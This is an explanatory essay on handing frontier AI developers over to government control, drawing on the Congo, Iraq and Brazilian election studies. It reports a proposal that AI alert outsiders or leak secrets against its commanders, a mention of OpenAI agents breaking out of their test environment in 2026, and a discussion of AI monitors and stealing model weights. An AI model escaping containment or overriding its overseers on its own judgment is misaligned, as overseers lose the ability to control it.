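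Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. They still expect the protections to help, because some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and because people who would lose out if a safeguard were removed could resist the change. Powerful people also have a reason to support the rules now, while none of them knows who will end up in charge.

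### Tighter control or wider access?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that measures against one danger can increase another. The threat of terrorists or of AI that escapes control is a reason to restrict access to models and secrets, but the threat of a small ruling group is a reason to spread access and publish more about how governments and companies use AI. Barak thinks neither extreme would work and favours narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither approach is automatically safe. It adds that concentrated power alone doesn't show that a catastrophe would follow, so anyone predicting one has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail.

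The balance also differs between capabilities. Davidson and colleagues suggest these rules:

| What the AI can do | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Design weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Find and exploit software flaws | Defenders of critical systems first, others later |
| Carry out AI research | The project's employees and outside auditors |
| Give political and strategic advice | The public where possible; otherwise staff, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

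These rules would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may have all four abilities. The project would have to release versions with some abilities blocked, and whoever could remove the blocks would still have exclusive access to those abilities.

Barak disagrees with Davidson and colleagues about what AI itself should do to prevent a coup. Davidson's group wants AI to refuse when someone asks it to help with one, and to alert independent people. Barak wouldn't give AI the authority to leak classified information, and doubts that a model in a secret facility could know enough to recognise a power grab. They disagree less about refusals than about leaks, since a model needs less independence to decline an unlawful order than to report its commander.

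Barak would rely on human oversight with better tools. An AI monitor can read huge numbers of documents, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so a government could show the monitor more secrets than it would show a human inspector. But Congress and the courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive branch they are supposed to check. If a successor gave them access to the strongest models only after a long security review, then for months nobody else could examine its officials' work with comparable tools.

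## How could a handover lead to disorder?

Disorder risk is the danger that a handover leaves nobody in reliable control, because secrets leak, staff leave, rival bodies claim authority or fighting breaks out. Rules that stop a successor from abusing its power are of little use if it never gains control. The best-known examples are rapid changes of government, such as those in the Congo in 1960 and Iraq in 2003.

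### Five months to leave the Congo

In 1955 a Belgian professor, Jef Van Bilsen, proposed preparing the Belgian Congo for independence over thirty years, which the colonial authorities considered far too fast. Riots in the capital in January 1959 changed attitudes. At a conference in Brussels a year later, Congolese delegates demanded independence in 1960, and Belgium agreed to June 30. That left five months to write a provisional constitution, hold the first national elections and form a government. The prime minister, Patrice Lumumba, completed his cabinet about a week before independence.

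Belgium planned to leave its officials and officers in their jobs, so that the Congolese would gain formal control while Belgians kept much of the effective control. It had trained hardly anyone to replace them. At most about 30 Congolese were university graduates, and only three Congolese held senior civil service posts. The army had about 24,000 African soldiers and 1,000 European officers, but no Congolese officers.

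On July 5, five days after independence, the Congolese army's Belgian commander told his soldiers that independence would change nothing for them, and troops mutinied that night. Prime Minister Lumumba dismissed him and began to replace the Belgian officers with Congolese ones. Attacks on Europeans spread, and most of the Belgian civil servants left within weeks.

Belgium sent in troops on July 10 without the new government's consent. The next day the mining province of Katanga, which supplied a large part of the country's revenue, declared independence with Belgian support. In September the president and Lumumba each announced he had dismissed the other, and the army's chief of staff, Joseph Mobutu, took power. Lumumba's enemies killed him in January 1961. United Nations troops ended Katanga's secession in January 1963.

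The short timetable made all this more likely, but a longer one would have helped only if Belgium had used it to train people. Belgium had governed the country since 1908 without producing a single Congolese officer. Even with more time, Belgian mining investors would still have wanted to keep Katanga's copper away from Lumumba.

### Two orders in Baghdad

American planners expected the Iraqi state to survive the invasion of 2003. In March, President George W. Bush agreed to remove only the top layer of Saddam Hussein's Baath Party and to use the Iraqi army to keep order. Paul Bremer, who arrived in Baghdad on May 12 to run the occupation, went much further. His first order banned the top four ranks of the party from public jobs and dismissed any full party member from the top three layers of management in ministries, universities and hospitals. His second order, on May 23, dissolved the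 army, the defence ministry and several security agencies.

Nobody knows exactly how many people lost their jobs under the first order. The occupation authority expected it to affect about 20,000. *Occupying Iraq* (Dobbins 2009), a history that draws on the authority's own documents, gives 30,000. *US Blunders in Iraq* (Pfiffner 2010) puts the total at 85,000 to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers who had joined the party to keep their jobs. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, cites *Occupying Iraq* for a figure of 10,000 departures in the first three months, supposedly fewer than the number of senior jobs that fall vacant when the US government changes. That comparison is doubtful, since a new American president fills only about 4,000 political posts. Some of the estimates also differ in whether they count everyone the order covered or only those who had already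 left.

The second order affected more people than the first. Pfiffner counts 385,000 members of the armed forces and 50,000 presidential guards. He also includes 285,000 employees of the Interior Ministry, but these were mostly police, and Dobbins says Bremer kept the police.

Bremer's defenders say the army had already dissolved itself, because its soldiers had deserted and looters had destroyed its bases. Pfiffner replies that American leaflets had told the soldiers not to fight, and that 137,000 had registered to return by the middle of May. Both accounts can be true. The army could not have returned to work immediately without barracks, but the Americans had a list of men who wanted to return and told them they had no jobs. Former soldiers rioted in several cities, and within weeks Bremer agreed to pay them. General David Petraeus, who commanded American troops in Mosul, later said the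 order to disband the army had created tens of thousands of additional enemies.

The effects of the first order, on de-Baathification, are harder to separate from the collapse that came before it. *Lessons of De-Baathification in Iraq* (2013), by ICTJ, a human rights organisation that studies such purges, says the order led to the collapse of many state functions. Pfiffner reports that a third of the Health Ministry's staff had to leave, along with eight of its twelve most senior officials. But looters and fires had already destroyed the buildings of 17 of the 20 ministries the Americans hoped to restart, and in mid-May none was working at more than 40% of capacity. Andy Bearpark, the occupation's director of operations, told the Iraq Inquiry that he thought critics exaggerated the order's effects, though he admitted he had no evidence.

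Keeping everyone would also have been risky. In an August 2003 poll, about 95% of Iraqis wanted at least some Baathists removed from office. ICTJ (2013) recommends vetting people individually instead of dismissing them by rank. The occupation allowed exceptions, but it then put a commission of Iraqi politicians in charge of the process, and the commission cancelled many of those exceptions. Bremer later acknowledged that giving the politicians control had been a mistake.

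Bremer dissolved the army and kept the police, which allows a rough comparison. The new army took several years to become fairly reliable. The police took longer, and were a source of insecurity in the meantime. Dobbins concludes that the main failure was rebuilding both forces too slowly. The comparison can't show how much violence came from sending armed men home without pay, but it suggests that keeping an organisation is not enough to prevent disorder if nobody rebuilds it.

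The occupation authority that took over was also short of staff. It never filled more than half of its middle and junior posts, and few of the people in them stayed longer than six months. Bremer formally had supreme authority, but 98% of the official American personnel in Iraq answered to military commanders instead of to him.

Bremer had wanted Iraqis to write a constitution and hold elections before they regained sovereignty. As the insurgency grew, the United States instead set a handover date of June 30, 2004, and Bremer transferred sovereignty two days early to forestall attacks. An unelected interim government gained formal control, while more than 100,000 American troops stayed. Under the original plan for a new Iraqi army, the first of three divisions would not have been ready until that autumn.

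### What happens when a mayor loses

Elections transfer power far more often than wars do, and close elections allow better tests of cause and effect. In *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (2018), Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco studied schools in Brazil, where a new mayor can replace many local employees. They compared towns where the governing party had narrowly lost with towns where it had narrowly won. The outcome of such a close election is close to chance, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike.

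*Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (American Economic Association, 2022) reports that a year after a change of ruling party, the share of schools that had replaced their headteacher was 28 percentage points higher, and the teacher replacement rate was 11 points higher. Test scores fell by about 0.08 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.05 in eighth. A drop of 0.08 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th, which is small for one child but roughly a third as large as the gains from some of the most successful school reforms.

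Akhtari and colleagues also found no change in staff turnover or scores at local schools that the mayor did not control, so a town-wide problem, such as rising crime, is unlikely to explain the decline. Spending on education did not fall either. The new headteachers had less experience, but this explained only part of the decline. Staff also reported less training and less cooperation, which suggests that the upheaval itself contributed. A later replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (2023), reproduced the main results with minor differences.

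A temporary disruption can do permanent harm if it comes at the wrong time. Arruda and Rocha (2024), in *Political Turnover and Fatal Government Transitions*, used close Brazilian elections to study health care. In towns where the mayor lost, prenatal appointments fell for a few months, and by December, the old government's last month, they were about 10% below the average. Among children whose mothers were in the second trimester during the transition, infant deaths rose by 0.96 per 1,000 births, or 6.7% of the average rate. Most of these deaths came after the new mayor had taken office, so voters could easily have blamed the new government for harm that began under the old one.

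The damage depends on how many jobs change hands along with the leadership. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu found in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* that political appointees in the US government came and went with the president's party between 1997 and 2019, but that career civil servants showed no such cycle. A handover that replaced an AI company's directors but kept its engineers would be closer to the American pattern.

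Changes of national government seem to do good on average. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2025) used national elections since 1946 to compare countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won. Countries where the incumbent lost did better over the next four years, by 0.28 standard deviations on an index of the economy, human development and democracy. The study found no decline in the quality of the civil service. New leaders may try harder because they still have to build a reputation. But these results come from countries with established rules for changing leaders, and no such rules exist for taking over an AI company.

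### Why famous failures mislead

The handovers in the Congo and Iraq are famous because they went badly. Suppose that 10 of every 100 handovers fail, and that historians write about nine of the 10 failures but only nine of the 90 successes. A reader would then know of 18 cases, half of them failures, and would estimate the risk of failure at 50% instead of 10%.

Studying only failures also can't show what caused them, because the same conditions may have been present in many successes. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960, and several of them had few trained officials. The former Belgian Congo was the only one where the army mutinied and the richest province seceded within two weeks.

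In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz objected to predicting the results of the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011 from the fall of communist regimes in Europe, a small and unusual group of cases. They tried to avoid this problem by collecting data on all 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people.

About 45% of leadership changes in these autocracies ended the regime as well. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than

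0.45 × 0.5 ≈ 23%

of leadership changes led to democracy. How the regime fell made a large difference. When a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion removed it, democracy followed less than one time in five. When it lost an election or its own members changed the rules, democracy followed nearly three times in four. Geddes and colleagues caution that they did not control for other differences, and dictators who agree to leave may govern countries that were easier to reform anyway.

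The data mainly record who ruled next, not whether anyone kept order, and a new dictatorship can be orderly. But most of the collapses were non-violent, which someone looking only at the Congo and Iraq would not expect.

Rulers' expectations about what will happen to them after they lose power may affect how they leave, since those who expect prison have a reason to resist. Among leaders who fell with their regimes, 60% escaped death, prison and exile if democracy followed, but only 27% did if another autocracy took over. The executives of an AI company face milder risks, but a successor that threatened them with ruin or prosecution would probably get less help from them.

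### Where an AI handover could break

No government has taken over a frontier AI developer, so nobody knows how often such a handover would fail. But companies have had some of the same problems on a smaller scale.

**Staff leave.** On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back in charge in less than a week. The board had formal control, but the employees could have taken most of the company's expertise elsewhere. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of another developer, Inflection AI, and reportedly paid the company $650 million. Inflection stayed in business but stopped competing at the frontier.

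A government that seized a laboratory might face a similar revolt. This is conjecture, and a general slowdown could make a revolt less likely, because competitors would also be cutting back on frontier work and might hire fewer people. The engineers could still go abroad, retire on their shares or work for a small company below the regulator's threshold.

**Two bodies claim authority.** In the Congo, the president and the prime minister each claimed to have dismissed the other. An AI company could receive contradictory orders from the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. Federal and state orders could also conflict, because the three bills in Congress would leave stronger state laws in force. If one body ordered engineers to shut a model down and another ordered them to keep it running for national defence, they would have to choose which to obey. Courts could eventually settle the dispute,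 but the engineers might have only hours to decide. The risk would depend largely on whether the law named one official whose order prevailed until a court ruled.

**Somebody copies the weights.** In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer with early access leaked a version of a model from the French company Mistral. Although neither company was handing over control, both had given copies to more people, which a handover would also do if it brought in evaluators, officials and new contractors.

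Copying takes little time. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second could send them in

(671 × 10⁹ × 8) ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 5,400 seconds

or an hour and a half. Plan A would limit the connections of its guarded data centres so severely that stealing a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage drives, according to Astral Codex Ten. For DeepSeek-R1 to take twenty years, the limit would have to be about 8,500 bits per second, or roughly 180 words of plain text a second for the whole data centre. A research site might manage with that, but a site that answered millions of customers could not. Such a site would need another way to tell an ordinary answer from a piece of the model.

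**Chips move to owners nobody monitors.** A company that is no longer allowed to train large models has less use for its chips, so it has a reason to sell or rent them out. If its revenue also falls, its creditors may insist that it do so. No slowdown has yet led to such a sale, but smugglers have moved chips past existing controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

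**Rivals exploit the gap.** Belgium and its mining companies were able to support Katanga because the Congolese government had lost control of its army. A foreign laboratory could similarly recruit unhappy engineers, or spies could attack a company's networks while the old security team was leaving and the new one was still learning the system. This is also conjecture. A rival that feared the same accidents might leave a laboratory in trouble alone.

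These failures could make one another worse. An engineer who leaves may know which passwords nobody has changed, and a regulator without engineers may not notice that a copy is missing. AI agents add a danger that the historical cases lacked, because they can keep working while people argue about who is in charge. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment even though an experienced team was running the company.

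### Would regulation scatter the technology?

Some opponents of a pause think regulation itself would cause disorder. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records a conversation with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. In antra's view, a lot of untracked computing power already exists, and a credible threat of regulation would raise its price on the grey market so much that chips would "scatter instantly". Research would spread too, because small teams have little reason to look for better training methods while the leading laboratories are likely to find them first, but would have good reason to look if those laboratories stopped.

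According to antra, covert AI is also more tempting than a covert nuclear weapon. A secret bomb deters nobody and has no everyday use, while a secret AI model can write software or plan strategy for its owner every day. On this view, somebody would break rules on training within three or four years.

The counter-argument is that frontier AI needs too much equipment to be hidden. Plan A, for example, estimates that inspectors could find all but 1.5% of existing chips.

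How many chips a secret project needs depends on what it wants to train. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the original FRONTIER Act, would therefore take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million days of work for one chip. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use about as much electricity as 35,000 American homes.

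| Training run | Chips needed for 90 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| The same capability after four years, if the computing it needs falls threefold each year | 400 | 0.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

Inspectors have a good chance of finding 32,000 chips in one place, but 400 would fit in an ordinary office building. MIRI cites an estimate that the number of chips needed for the same work falls threefold each year, though the fall might be slower if the leading laboratories stopped looking for better methods. At that rate, a site that is easy to find today would be easy to hide after about four years, which is close to antra's estimate of how long regulation could last.

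Scattered chips are also less useful for training than the same number in one building, because training requires them to exchange data constantly. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model on computers spread over three continents, but the model had only 10 billion weights, about 1.5% as many as DeepSeek-R1. Better methods could reduce the disadvantage of using scattered chips.

The threat of scattering is therefore a stronger objection to a long halt than to a short slowdown, and to rules on research, which needs few chips, than to rules on the largest training runs. A limit that some people evade can still delay most of the work, so antra sets too high a standard in claiming that one real weakness is enough to make a pause infeasible. But even a little evasion would matter if a small secret project could cause a catastrophe by itself.

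### A fast transfer or a slow one?

Evidence from Brazil suggests that waiting can do harm, even though the Congo and Iraq seem to show that governments should take their time. Toral's *Lame-duck governments disrupt the bureaucracy and service delivery before leaving office* reports that home health visits, check-ups and vaccinations fell by between 8% and 39% during the roughly three months between a mayor's defeat and departure. Toral recommends shorter transitions.

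Defeated mayors dismissed 42% more temporary workers, partly to comply with hiring rules before anyone investigated them. They had reason to worry, because courts convicted 17% of candidates who had barely lost, compared with 6% of those who had barely won, according to a study that Arruda and Rocha cite. Defeated mayors also hired 30% more permanent staff, sometimes to use up money their successors could have spent on their own supporters. Meanwhile, they lost control of their staff. A local health official told Toral that tenured employees "cross their arms because there's no manager to hold them accountable", according to MIT News.

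Brazil restricts hiring and firing for three months before and after an election, but Toral found that politicians act before the restrictions begin. An AI company that knew its chips would be frozen on March 1 could sell them in February. An employee who expected a government takeover could copy the model's weights before the auditors arrived.

A simple formula shows the trade-off. Suppose a transfer takes *T* months, the loss from lack of preparation is *A* ÷ *T*, and the loss from hiding and resistance is *h* × *T*. The total is smallest when

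*T* = √(*A* ÷ *h*)

With *A* = 36 and *h* = 1, the best transfer takes six months. If assets disappear four times as fast, so that *h* = 4, it takes three. The numbers and the shape of the formula are made up, and real losses may come in jumps, as when one employee copies everything in an afternoon. But the formula does show why no single pace suits every part of a technology:

| What changes hands | Danger if the transfer is fast | Danger if it is slow |
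|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The successor does not know who already has copies | More people have time to make copies |
| Chips | Services that customers depend on stop | Owners sell them or move them abroad |
| People | Staff resign before they have taught anyone | Competitors recruit them while they wait |
| Legal authority | Badly written rules fail in court | Lobbyists weaken the rules, or two bodies share power |

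Weights can disappear within hours, but learning how a laboratory works takes months. On the first day, a successor could therefore restrict access to the weights and record where the chips are, then take over management gradually, as Intelsat did with its satellites. The staff would need to know early that they would keep their jobs. In 1946, many staff at Los Alamos did not know this, and the laboratory lost people it needed.

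A surprise transfer gives companies less chance to hide assets, but it also feels like a seizure, and Geddes and colleagues found that forced changes had worse political results than negotiated ones. A government could partly avoid choosing between surprise and negotiation by negotiating general rules long before it needed them and keeping only the starting date secret. Companies could still move assets as soon as negotiations began, so the government would want to register large chip clusters first.

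Preparing early also reduces the chance of writing bad rules in a panic. antra thinks only a pessimist about AI would accept a law passed after an accident if it had a 50% chance of being good and a 50% chance of doing lasting damage. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* is more cautious about a pause than its author had been, but still concludes that a slowdown could work if someone planned it thoroughly before the crisis. antra expected professional politicians to discard such a plan when the crisis came. Roughly this happened in Iraq, where the president approved a plan to keep the army and Bremer's order replaced it about ten weeks later.
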